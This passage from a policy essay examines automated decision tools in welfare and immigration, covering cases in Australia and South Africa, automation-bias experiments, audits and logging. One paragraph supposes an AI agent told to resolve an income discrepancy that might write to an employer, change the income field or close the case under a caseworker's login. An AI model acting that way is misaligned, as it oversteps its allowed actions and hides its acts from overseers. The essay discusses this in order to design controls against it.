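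Both agencies had quality checks, but staff did them assuming that automatic cancellation was lawful. The Ombudsman therefore thought Services Australia's checks were unlikely to have found the problem. As with the Michigan investigators who accepted averaging, the checkers shared the mistake they were supposed to catch. Outside lawyers raised the legal problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 but didn't pause the cancellations until July.

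By 1 December 2025, the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman found the compensation process unfair, partly because people who wanted to claim more had to track down old information to make up for the government's error. Robodebt's recipients had faced a similar task.

The compensation figures don't show how many people would have kept their payments if an official had used discretion. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* says the department focuses on people most likely to have suffered a loss and considers, for example, whether someone no longer needed income support. Whether someone suffered a loss is a separate question from whether cancelling their payment was appropriate.

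The government has since announced A$44 million for the framework, largely to pay for human decision-makers who will consider each person's circumstances, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). This would put an official at the step where one was missing, but officials can take something like a hospital stay into account only if they know about it. The Ombudsman found that the outside companies that run employment services, and that report many of the failures, give Services Australia too little information about job seekers' circumstances.

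### South Africa's bank check

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people who had lost their income during the pandemic. About 8 million people now receive R370 a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants against government databases and asks banks how much money has gone into the applicants' accounts. The limit on these deposits is R624 a month.

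A bank check can be accurate but still mislead, because it shows how much money an applicant received but not why. Her sister may have sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother, for example. Regulations from April 2022 made the bank check decisive if it conflicted with the databases. Gaffley, a legal scholar, writes that the rules treated automated verdicts as definitive in many cases.

An applicant could appeal to a tribunal, but the regulations barred her from submitting any evidence that she hadn't provided with her application. A letter from the sister would arrive too late, even though the applicant might not have known she needed it until SASSA turned her down. Michigan's agency noted that hearings often bring out facts it had never seen, which is much of the value of an appeal. According to allAfrica (2026), the campaigners who challenged the grant rules said that 99% of appeals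 failed and called this a sign of systemic failure. It could also mean that nearly all the original decisions were right, but when a tribunal can't hear new evidence, its agreement with the computer is a very poor test of whether the decision was right.

In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the campaigners in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). He accepted that the government needs safeguards when it hands out public money, but held that they must be reasonable and fair and must not deliberately exclude people who qualify. According to Gaffley, the court struck down the regulations that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The law firm Fasken's summary, *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), adds that the judge criticised outdated databases and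 required the government to accept new evidence on appeal. The government had already conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

South Africa's Treasury made a serious case for the bank check. It said that no other method could show an individual's income as reliably, and that ignoring loans and gifts could raise the cost of the grant by as much as R60 billion a year. With 14 million applications in March 2023, officials could not have investigated every applicant by hand. The Treasury also argued that a wider appeal process would correct wrongful refusals. This is a reasonable way to combine mass automation with human judgment, but it works only if officials can consider information the computer missed when they decide appeals, which the existing rules prevented.

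The number of people the checks wrongly excluded is uncertain. In the grant's first months, SASSA rejected 2.1 million applicants because they appeared in the unemployment insurance database. It later said up to 85% of those rejections may have been wrong, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*. The campaigners also cited a 2021 research report suggesting that 35% of eligible applicants, or about 4.5 million people, were being wrongly rejected. That estimate drew on discussions with officials about the age of the data and predates the 2022 rules.

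Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the new regulations took effect in April 2022. The government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 and accepted only online applications, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to faulty checks. The limit rose to R624 later that year.

The High Court gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, according to GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. At the appeal hearing on 25 August 2026, the government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reported. The High Court also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit over time, so that figure does not measure the cost of more accurate checks. The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment, so it is uncertain whether the January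 2025 ruling will stand. The social development department was still waiting for the appeal ruling when it later briefed a parliamentary committee, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

### Why scandals don't give a failure rate

All four systems led to an inquiry, a review or a lawsuit because something seemed to have gone wrong. To estimate how often automated matching fails, we would also need to know about the systems that nobody investigated. The official reports on these four would read the same whether they were the only failures among 40 systems (10%) or among 4,000 (0.1%).

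The percentages within each case are also easy to misuse. Michigan's 85% is the share of one system's automatic fraud findings that the state later reversed. A benefits agency in another state can't use that figure to estimate how likely its own data match is to be wrong, and the figure doesn't show how MiDAS compares with earlier fraud investigations. Officials working by hand may also have accused innocent people, but in smaller numbers that attracted less attention.

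A system that hasn't been investigated may still be unsound. DEWR learned that its cancellations might be unlawful only by chance, while its lawyers were working on something else. The people affected were poor, and many would have struggled to bring a case. Errors in claimants' favour are even less likely to come to light, since claimants have little reason to report them.

Failures of machine learning may be harder to discover than the ones described here. Robodebt repeated one simple mistake, so people could compare their letters, recognise the pattern and redo the arithmetic. A model that weighs dozens of factors might wrongly flag one claimant because of her address and another because of gaps in her employment. Neither would have much reason to suspect a shared problem, and a lawyer would find it harder to combine their cases. A lack of scandals about AI tools is therefore weak evidence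 that they work well.

A benefits agency could measure its failure rate by drawing a random sample of its computer matches, including unchallenged ones. Staff would work out each person's entitlement from payslips and other original documents, without seeing the computer's result. In the food-assistance programme described earlier, states already review a sample of cases for payment errors. An agency that did the same for its matches would also have to check its method of calculating entitlement, since reviewers who averaged annual wages would have approved most of Robodebt's debts.

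## Controls over overrides and over the record

A random check of computer matches finds errors only after people have lost money. An agency can also act earlier by changing what an official does before accepting a recommendation and what the software may write into the case file. Researchers have tested a few of these controls in experiments, with mixed results. The case for most of the others rests on a law or a plausible argument.

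### Judging the case before seeing the advice

An official who sees a warning before she opens a file may read everything in it as confirmation. To prevent this, the software can hide its output until she has recorded her own judgment. The worker handling our food-assistance applicant's case would read the pay stubs and enter the income she thinks is right. She would then see the flag and could still change her mind.

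Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read three criminal cases, with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and received assessments they believed came from an AI system. In the third case, the assessment contradicted the statements. About half the participants gave their own verdict before seeing the assessment. The others saw it first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their verdict.

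| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Gave own verdict first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict was right | 66% | 37% |
| Right when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43% | 34% |
| Kept the AI's wrong assessment | 14% | 20% |
| Changed it to "medium" probability of guilt | 43% | 46% |

People who judged first did much better until they saw the wrong assessment. At least 17 of the 49 who had been right then switched to a wrong answer, and the remaining gap between the groups (43% against 34%) could be due to chance. Few people in either group fully accepted the assessment, but many chose "medium" instead, which an override log would count as independent judgment. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had much the same result. Only 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

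Another experiment, often cited as support for judging first, doesn't isolate that control. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to get it. Across these three designs, 48% of people followed a wrong suggestion about the ingredient, compared with 64% when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the delay or the button may have worked as well as judging first.

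All three designs also failed to prevent most of the errors caused by wrong AI advice. On questions the AI got wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people using the ordinary designs and 27% for people using the designs meant to make them think. Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, which suggests that busy caseworkers would look for ways around such designs.

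Other results conflict. Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made their own prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then revised theirs. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three interventions of this kind did not reduce the AI's biasing effect. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that such interventions can make automation bias worse.

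There is only weak support for the idea that officials make better decisions if they record their own judgment before seeing the tool's output, but the practice may be more useful as a measurement. The first judgment is a fairly direct estimate of what the official would have done without the tool, which override logs can't provide. If an official first enters "approve", sees a warning and then denies the claim, the warning probably changed the outcome. The estimate will be poor if officials enter careless first answers because they know advice is coming.

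Hiding the tool's output at first means the official has to read the whole file unaided, which loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save. An agency could limit this by initially hiding the output in only a random tenth of cases. Hiding it also does nothing about triage, because the software has already determined which files reach the official.

Agudo and colleagues go further and suggest that the official should decide first, the AI should offer a second opinion, and an independent person or committee should settle any disagreement. This would keep the official from changing a correct first judgment. But if the official and the AI disagreed in 20% of 1,000 cases, someone else would have to decide 200 of them again, and the experiments didn't test whether that third person would do any better.

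### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Many agencies make it more work to disagree with a tool than to agree with it. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend. An official who changes its estimate needs another person to validate the change, according to Agudo and colleagues. They also cite a finding that officials disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. The extra step may not be why officials disagreed so rarely. They may think the ratings are sensible, and 18% could still be well above the rate for other inmates.

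The Home Office's IPIC tool has a similar imbalance, since staff must explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day, and accepting one takes five seconds while explaining a rejection takes three minutes. Accepting them all would take her five minutes and rejecting them all would take three hours, not counting any work on the cases themselves.

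An agency can remove this incentive by requiring the same thing whether an official accepts or overrides a recommendation, such as a sentence naming the document that supports the choice. Officials may paste in stock sentences, as Canadian visa officers did. Green notes that some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and lists this among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Requiring reasons for accepting a recommendation needs the same evaluation. The agency could also stop requiring reasons, which would make the two choices equally easy but leave nothing to examine on appeal.

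For benefits, there is a good case for basing the requirement to explain a decision on its outcome. An official would explain every denial or cut, whether or not the tool recommended it, but would not have to explain approvals. The paperwork would then discourage only the decisions that can leave a family without food. This rule would also make overpayments slightly easier, so a state that pays penalties for overpaying may resist it.

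### Planting wrong recommendations

A manager can test whether officials notice errors by giving them cases with recommendations she knows are wrong. She might take a closed benefit file, change the name and attach a false warning about income. If an official accepts the warning and denies the benefit, the system blocks the denial and tells the official that the case was a test.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes such a test, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Experience gave some protection, but an employer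 who relied on seniority alone would have badly overestimated it.

An office would have to plant far fewer errors than that, or staff would waste time and stop trusting the tool even when it was right. Suppose a worker handles 500 cases a month and five of them are tests. If she catches four of the five in the first month, her manager has learned almost nothing. If she catches 45 out of 60 over a year, her rate is about 75%, give or take 11 percentage points. Results for the whole office would be available sooner and fairer to use than individual scores.

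The radiology study measured how easily wrong advice misled people, but it didn't test whether planting errors makes them more careful afterwards. Such an effect seems plausible, but workers may learn to spot the kind of error their manager plants, such as a wrong name, and still miss a model that overrates everyone from one neighbourhood. Staff should know in advance that tests happen, and nobody should plant an error in a live claim, because a family could lose its benefits if the safeguard failed.

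Warning officials is much cheaper. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI, particularly when they stressed its risk of error. But a warning didn't stop the European recruiters and bankers described earlier from following the biased tool. So an agency can't assume a warning works until it tests the warning on its own staff.

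### Checking the facts before taking anything away

The United States has required one of these controls since 1988. The *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (U.S. Congress, 1988) sets conditions for comparing government databases about people and creates a Data Integrity Board within federal agencies. Ortiz (2022) explains in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that Congress wanted more administrative control over these matching programmes.

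The main duties appear in staff instructions from the Social Security Administration (1997). Before taking any adverse action based on a computer match, the agency must independently verify the data it obtained and give the person advance notice. Suppose a match links a disability claimant to a bank account holding $9,000. Before stopping her payments, the agency would have to confirm with the bank or the claimant that the account exists and belongs to her, and then tell her what it plans to do. If the account belongs to somebody with the same name, the agency could find out at either step, before her payments stop.

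The law has two relevant exceptions. The agency's Data Integrity Board can waive verification in some circumstances. According to the text of the Privacy Act published by the Department of Justice, the rules also exclude matches that use only an agency's own systems of records, unless the purpose is to act against federal employees. A risk score that an agency calculates only from its own case files would therefore probably fall outside the rules, even if officials relied on it heavily.

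Verifying data is also not enough if the agency draws a false conclusion from it. Under Robodebt, a careful official could have confirmed the annual income figures with the tax office and still raised a false debt. When a benefit depends on fortnightly income, the agency has to verify what the person earned in each fortnight.

Contacting claimants exposed some wrong fraud findings in Michigan. But no one seems to have compared similar claimants with and without verification, so the number of wrongful decisions the 1988 law has prevented is unknown.

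Officials will also check more if checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. So a flag that reads only "income discrepancy" is less useful to our worker than one that opens the pay stub and the employer's letter beside the figure from the interview.

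### Keeping the tool out of the decision fields

The SNAP rules already bar contractors from entering data in any field that could affect eligibility. An agency can restrict software the same way by giving the tool its own account, which can read files and save drafts but cannot enter data in the fields that settle a claim. A person must enter the result.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this kind of restriction "action control". Ordinary access control limits which data a program can see. Action control also limits what the program may infer, which other tools it may use and what it may do, and the system checks these limits each time the program acts. The terms are the paper's own, but the distinction is useful because a tool that needs to read a whole case file rarely needs permission to change it.

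This matters more with AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of steps by themselves. The bots in Texas and New Mexico follow fixed rules, so the states can list in advance every entry they might make. A state couldn't do that for an agent told to "resolve the income discrepancy" in our applicant's file. The agent might write to her employer, change the income field or close the case. If it used the caseworker's login, the record would also attribute whatever it did to the caseworker.

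An agency that blocks AI from changing the field marked "decision" also has to trace what every other field triggers. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, an entry about a job seeker's excuse was enough to trigger a cancellation. Factual entries need controls too, because a scanner that misreads a pay stub can determine the outcome of a case without changing the decision field. Marking such figures as provisional until a person has compared them with the original would help, though people can start confirming them without checking.

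A complete ban on software writing to the record would also delay some decisions. Canada's triage models approve the eligibility of routine visa applicants, who would wait longer if an officer had to enter every approval. A sensible compromise for many programmes is to let software record favourable decisions and leave refusals, cuts and penalties to people. This protects applicants from a wrongful automatic refusal, but the software may still put them in a slower queue.

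USDA adopted its restriction on contractors after bad experiences, and its reasons apply fairly well to software that knows little about a household. But those experiences don't show how many errors a ban on automatic entries prevents, or how many new ones people introduce when they copy results by hand.

### Showing where each entry came from

If a tool may add anything to the file, the record should show which entries are the tool's. It should also keep what the tool produced, the information it used and the version that was running. In our applicant's case, the file might look like this:

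| Entry (invented example) | Who or what made it | Kept with the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income of $2,900 | Scanner, confirmed by the caseworker | Image of the pay stub, time of confirmation |
| Income warning | Risk model, version 4.2 | Score and every input |
| "Approve" | Caseworker, before seeing the warning | Time of entry |
| "Deny" | Caseworker, after seeing the warning | Her reason, the documents she opened |

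Suppose the pay stub actually showed $1,900. On appeal, the agency could rerun version 4.2 with the correct figure. If the warning disappears, the scanner's mistake caused it, and the caseworker's change from "approve" to "deny" is good evidence that the warning caused the denial. Without the old version, the agency would have to test a newer model, which might treat the same figures differently.

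Rerunning the software is less useful for a language model, which can produce different text each time, so the agency needs to keep the summary that the official read. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "decision–action lineage" for a chain of records from the source data through the recommendation and decision to the effect on the person. The chain includes an entry whenever one AI agent hands work to another, a point where an investigator could otherwise lose track of who did what.

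Keeping all this creates another store of personal data, a reasonable concern that Canada's immigration department has raised about Chinook. A log of the documents an official opened can also be used to monitor her work. An agency can restrict access and delete the material once the time for appeals has passed, but some faults are discovered only years later. So it could keep a small random sample for longer and require the vendor by contract to preserve old versions.

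These records make it possible to find out later what went wrong, which refused visa applicants in Canada have struggled to do. They don't improve the original decision, so nobody should expect a trial to show that they do.

### Auditing cases that nobody flagged

An official can't tell from one file that a model overrates a whole group of people. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore distinguish between overseeing individual outputs as they appear and "systemic" oversight, in which someone looks at many cases and can retrain or redesign the tool. They add a third layer to enforce laws and contracts. Their framework is a proposal from a research seminar and still needs testing, but a random audit is a simple way to put the systemic part into practice.

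Suppose officials accept 10,000 recommendations a year and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. An auditor draws 50 of the accepted cases at random and works out the right answer in each. The chance that all 50 are correct is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the auditor has about a 64% chance of finding at least one error. With 150 cases, that chance rises to about 95%.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half of them, it is as if only 1% of the cases were wrong:

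| Share of cases with an error the auditor would recognise | Sample of 50 | Sample of 150 | Sample of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 95% |

An agency would be making a serious mistake if it announced that its tool was safe after checking 50 files and finding no errors. Even with no errors in 150 files, an error rate of nearly 2% would be plausible. An auditor who finds an error also learns little about how common errors are. If the auditor found three in 150 files, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%.

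The sample has to include cases the tool didn't flag. A state that rechecks only flagged SNAP claims will learn how many flags were false, but nothing about the families whose underpayments the tool missed. Errors may be rarer among unflagged cases, so that part of the sample needs to be larger. If 0.5% of unflagged cases contained an error, the state would have to review about 600 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The state should also sample denied applications to catch wrongful denials, which its payment error rate doesn't include.

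A separate sample of overrides, broken down by official, would show who improves on the tool and who makes its results worse.

The auditor should work from original documents and see neither the tool's output nor the official's decision until she has reached her own answer. Otherwise she may follow the same wrong advice. She also needs to question the method, because an auditor who accepted income averaging would have approved most of Robodebt's debts however many files she checked. At 40 minutes a file, 150 files would take 100 hours, which is manageable for a state agency but a burden for a small one.

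### Notice, appeal and the power to stop the tool

Notice lets the person affected by a decision, who knows the facts, check them. Kémy Adé, the scientist whom Canada refused permanent residence, immediately spotted the false job duties in her letter. A useful notice would give the facts behind the decision, the software's role and the way to correct a mistake. It should arrive before payments stop, as the American matching law requires.

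Agencies worry that disclosure will help people cheat, which is plausible for some criteria. A claimant who knows that the model ignores bank balances under a certain amount could keep hers just below it. But the agency can keep that threshold secret and still tell her that it thinks she has a second job.

An appeal helps only if the reviewer can depart from the tool's output and consider new evidence. South Africa's grant tribunal couldn't consider new evidence. The reviewer should also work through the evidence before looking at the score, for the same reason the original official should.

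Green doubts that a right to human review after an automated decision offers much protection. People have to ask for it after the decision has harmed them, many lack the knowledge or money to do so, and a remedy can take a long time. He also expects reviewers to override algorithms badly. That objection is weaker when an appeal turns up a missing payslip, because the reviewer then has a fact that neither the tool nor the first official had, and doesn't need to predict better than the tool.

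His point about the burden on claimants is harder to answer. Suppose a faulty match wrongly ends benefits for 100 people, ten of them appeal, and all ten win. If the agency corrects only those ten cases, the other 90 people still go without benefits they are owed. After each successful appeal, the agency should therefore search for other cases with the same fault, which it can do only if it has kept the inputs and recorded which version of the system made the match.

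Somebody must also have the power to switch the tool off. In an opinion article for FedScoop, *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, the lawyer Arthur D. Sidney argues that a reviewer may satisfy a formal requirement without having the time, information or authority to challenge a system. He wants agencies to name officials who can override or suspend a system before they deploy it. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it, and warn that badly designed oversight can give them the responsibility without the power.

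Naming an official who can suspend a tool may not be enough. In Australia, the employment department let the unlawful benefit cancellations continue for months after it received draft legal advice. An official who suspends a tool takes responsibility for the backlog, while the harm from leaving it on is spread across people she will never meet. The agency can make her choice easier by setting a trigger in advance, such as stopping the tool if an audit of 150 cases finds more than five wrongful denials.

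An agency also needs a way to work without the tool. Green cites research suggesting that people's skills can deteriorate when a machine takes over part of their job. A benefits office that has relied on automated checks for five years may have nobody left who can do them quickly by hand. To prevent this, it would have to keep some staff in practice, which costs money every year even if the office never has to work without the tool.

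### Justifying the tool before adopting it

All of the controls so far rest on the assumption that the agency should have the tool. Under Green's own proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency would first have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, and couldn't switch the algorithm on until the public or an elected body had approved the justification.

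The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, because he thinks their harms would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision requires and how far it can trust the algorithm. Trust here means that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests for accuracy and fairness on this particular task and that outsiders can inspect it. The tests would be stricter for decisions with higher stakes.

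| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, wholly or mostly | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

A tool that checks whether a household's income is under a fixed limit might belong in the bottom left. A score for judges setting bail belongs on the right, because a judge must weigh the defendant's liberty as well as the risk.

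An agency that wants people and the algorithm to work together must show that they can. Green suggests cheap experiments with members of the public to find problems, followed by laboratory tests with the officials who would use the tool. A state buying a SNAP risk score could give 200 caseworkers old files, show half of them the score, include some deliberate errors in the scores, and count the caseworkers' mistakes. The state would adopt the tool only if caseworkers made better decisions with it and caught enough of the wrong scores. The report would also have to explain how the agency will monitor the tool after adoption, such as by checking overrides for racial disparities.

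For the approval stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to report publicly on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's permission. State and federal agencies could instead publish their proposals and answer comments, as they already do for new regulations.

The proposal deals well with Green's complaint that human oversight shifts blame to frontline workers. If a risk score led a caseworker to wrongly deny food assistance, people would first ask for the document in which her agency's leaders claimed that caseworkers could catch such errors. The leaders would find it harder to blame her if they had never tested that claim.

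It also has weaknesses. Officials with a full caseload may behave differently from the same officials in a laboratory, and their behaviour may change after a year. The Colorado child protection trial produced better evidence than a laboratory could, but only because real teams used the score on real families. A strict reading of Green's rule could prevent such trials. Approving a tool for a limited randomised trial, with full approval to follow if it works, would avoid this.

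Public approval protects people only as far as the public cares about them. A city council may closely examine a tool that watches every resident but approve one that selects migrants for enforcement with little scrutiny. Bans on unacceptable uses help with the worst cases, though people have to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

Time is another obstacle, since Florida's deadline for finding a SNAP analytics vendor left little room for experiments and public meetings. Green would probably answer that his rule is meant to resist this kind of pressure, and in Florida a bad tool could also worsen an expensive error rate. He said in 2022 that no policy required agencies to test people and an algorithm together before deployment, so his full procedure still lacks the kind of evidence he wants agencies to provide.

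### The cost in time and judgment

The main objection to these controls is that they delay decisions and may make them worse. A family waiting for food assistance may go hungry while someone checks the decision again. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. In bail decisions, many judges' overrides were no better than random.

The food experiment also supports the objection. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 42% of the time without the AI and about 57% of the time with it. The designs that made people think reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but Buçinca and colleagues found no improvement in overall accuracy. If an agency makes its staff more suspicious of a good tool, they will reject some correct advice along with the wrong advice.

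Green notes that European and British regulators have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This guidance could encourage managers who want to avoid that label to ask for more overrides, whether or not the overrides are right.

The objection is strong against any control meant to make officials disagree more, but much weaker against keeping inputs, labelling entries or auditing a random sample. These measures don't require the official to change her decision, and they add little to the time a claimant waits. Without such records, an agency also can't know whether its officials' overrides are as poor as critics fear.

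Slow controls can be reserved for decisions that do serious harm if they are wrong. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a month, 1,000 of which are heading for denial, and verifying the facts takes 20 minutes per case. Checking every case would take about 3,300 hours, while checking only the denials would take about 330. If 5% of the denials were wrong and the checks caught them all, the office would spend just under seven hours for each wrongful denial it prevented. It would recover some of that time by handling fewer appeals. The checks wouldn't delay families whose claims were heading for approval.

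The objection will still be right for some decisions. If audits show that a tool applies a fixed income limit more accurately than officials do, and that their review adds more errors than it removes, the agency should drop the review and use the officials' time for notices and appeals. Green accepts this for decisions that need little discretion. The agency would then have to stop telling claimants that an official decides, and comply with the rules for automated decisions.
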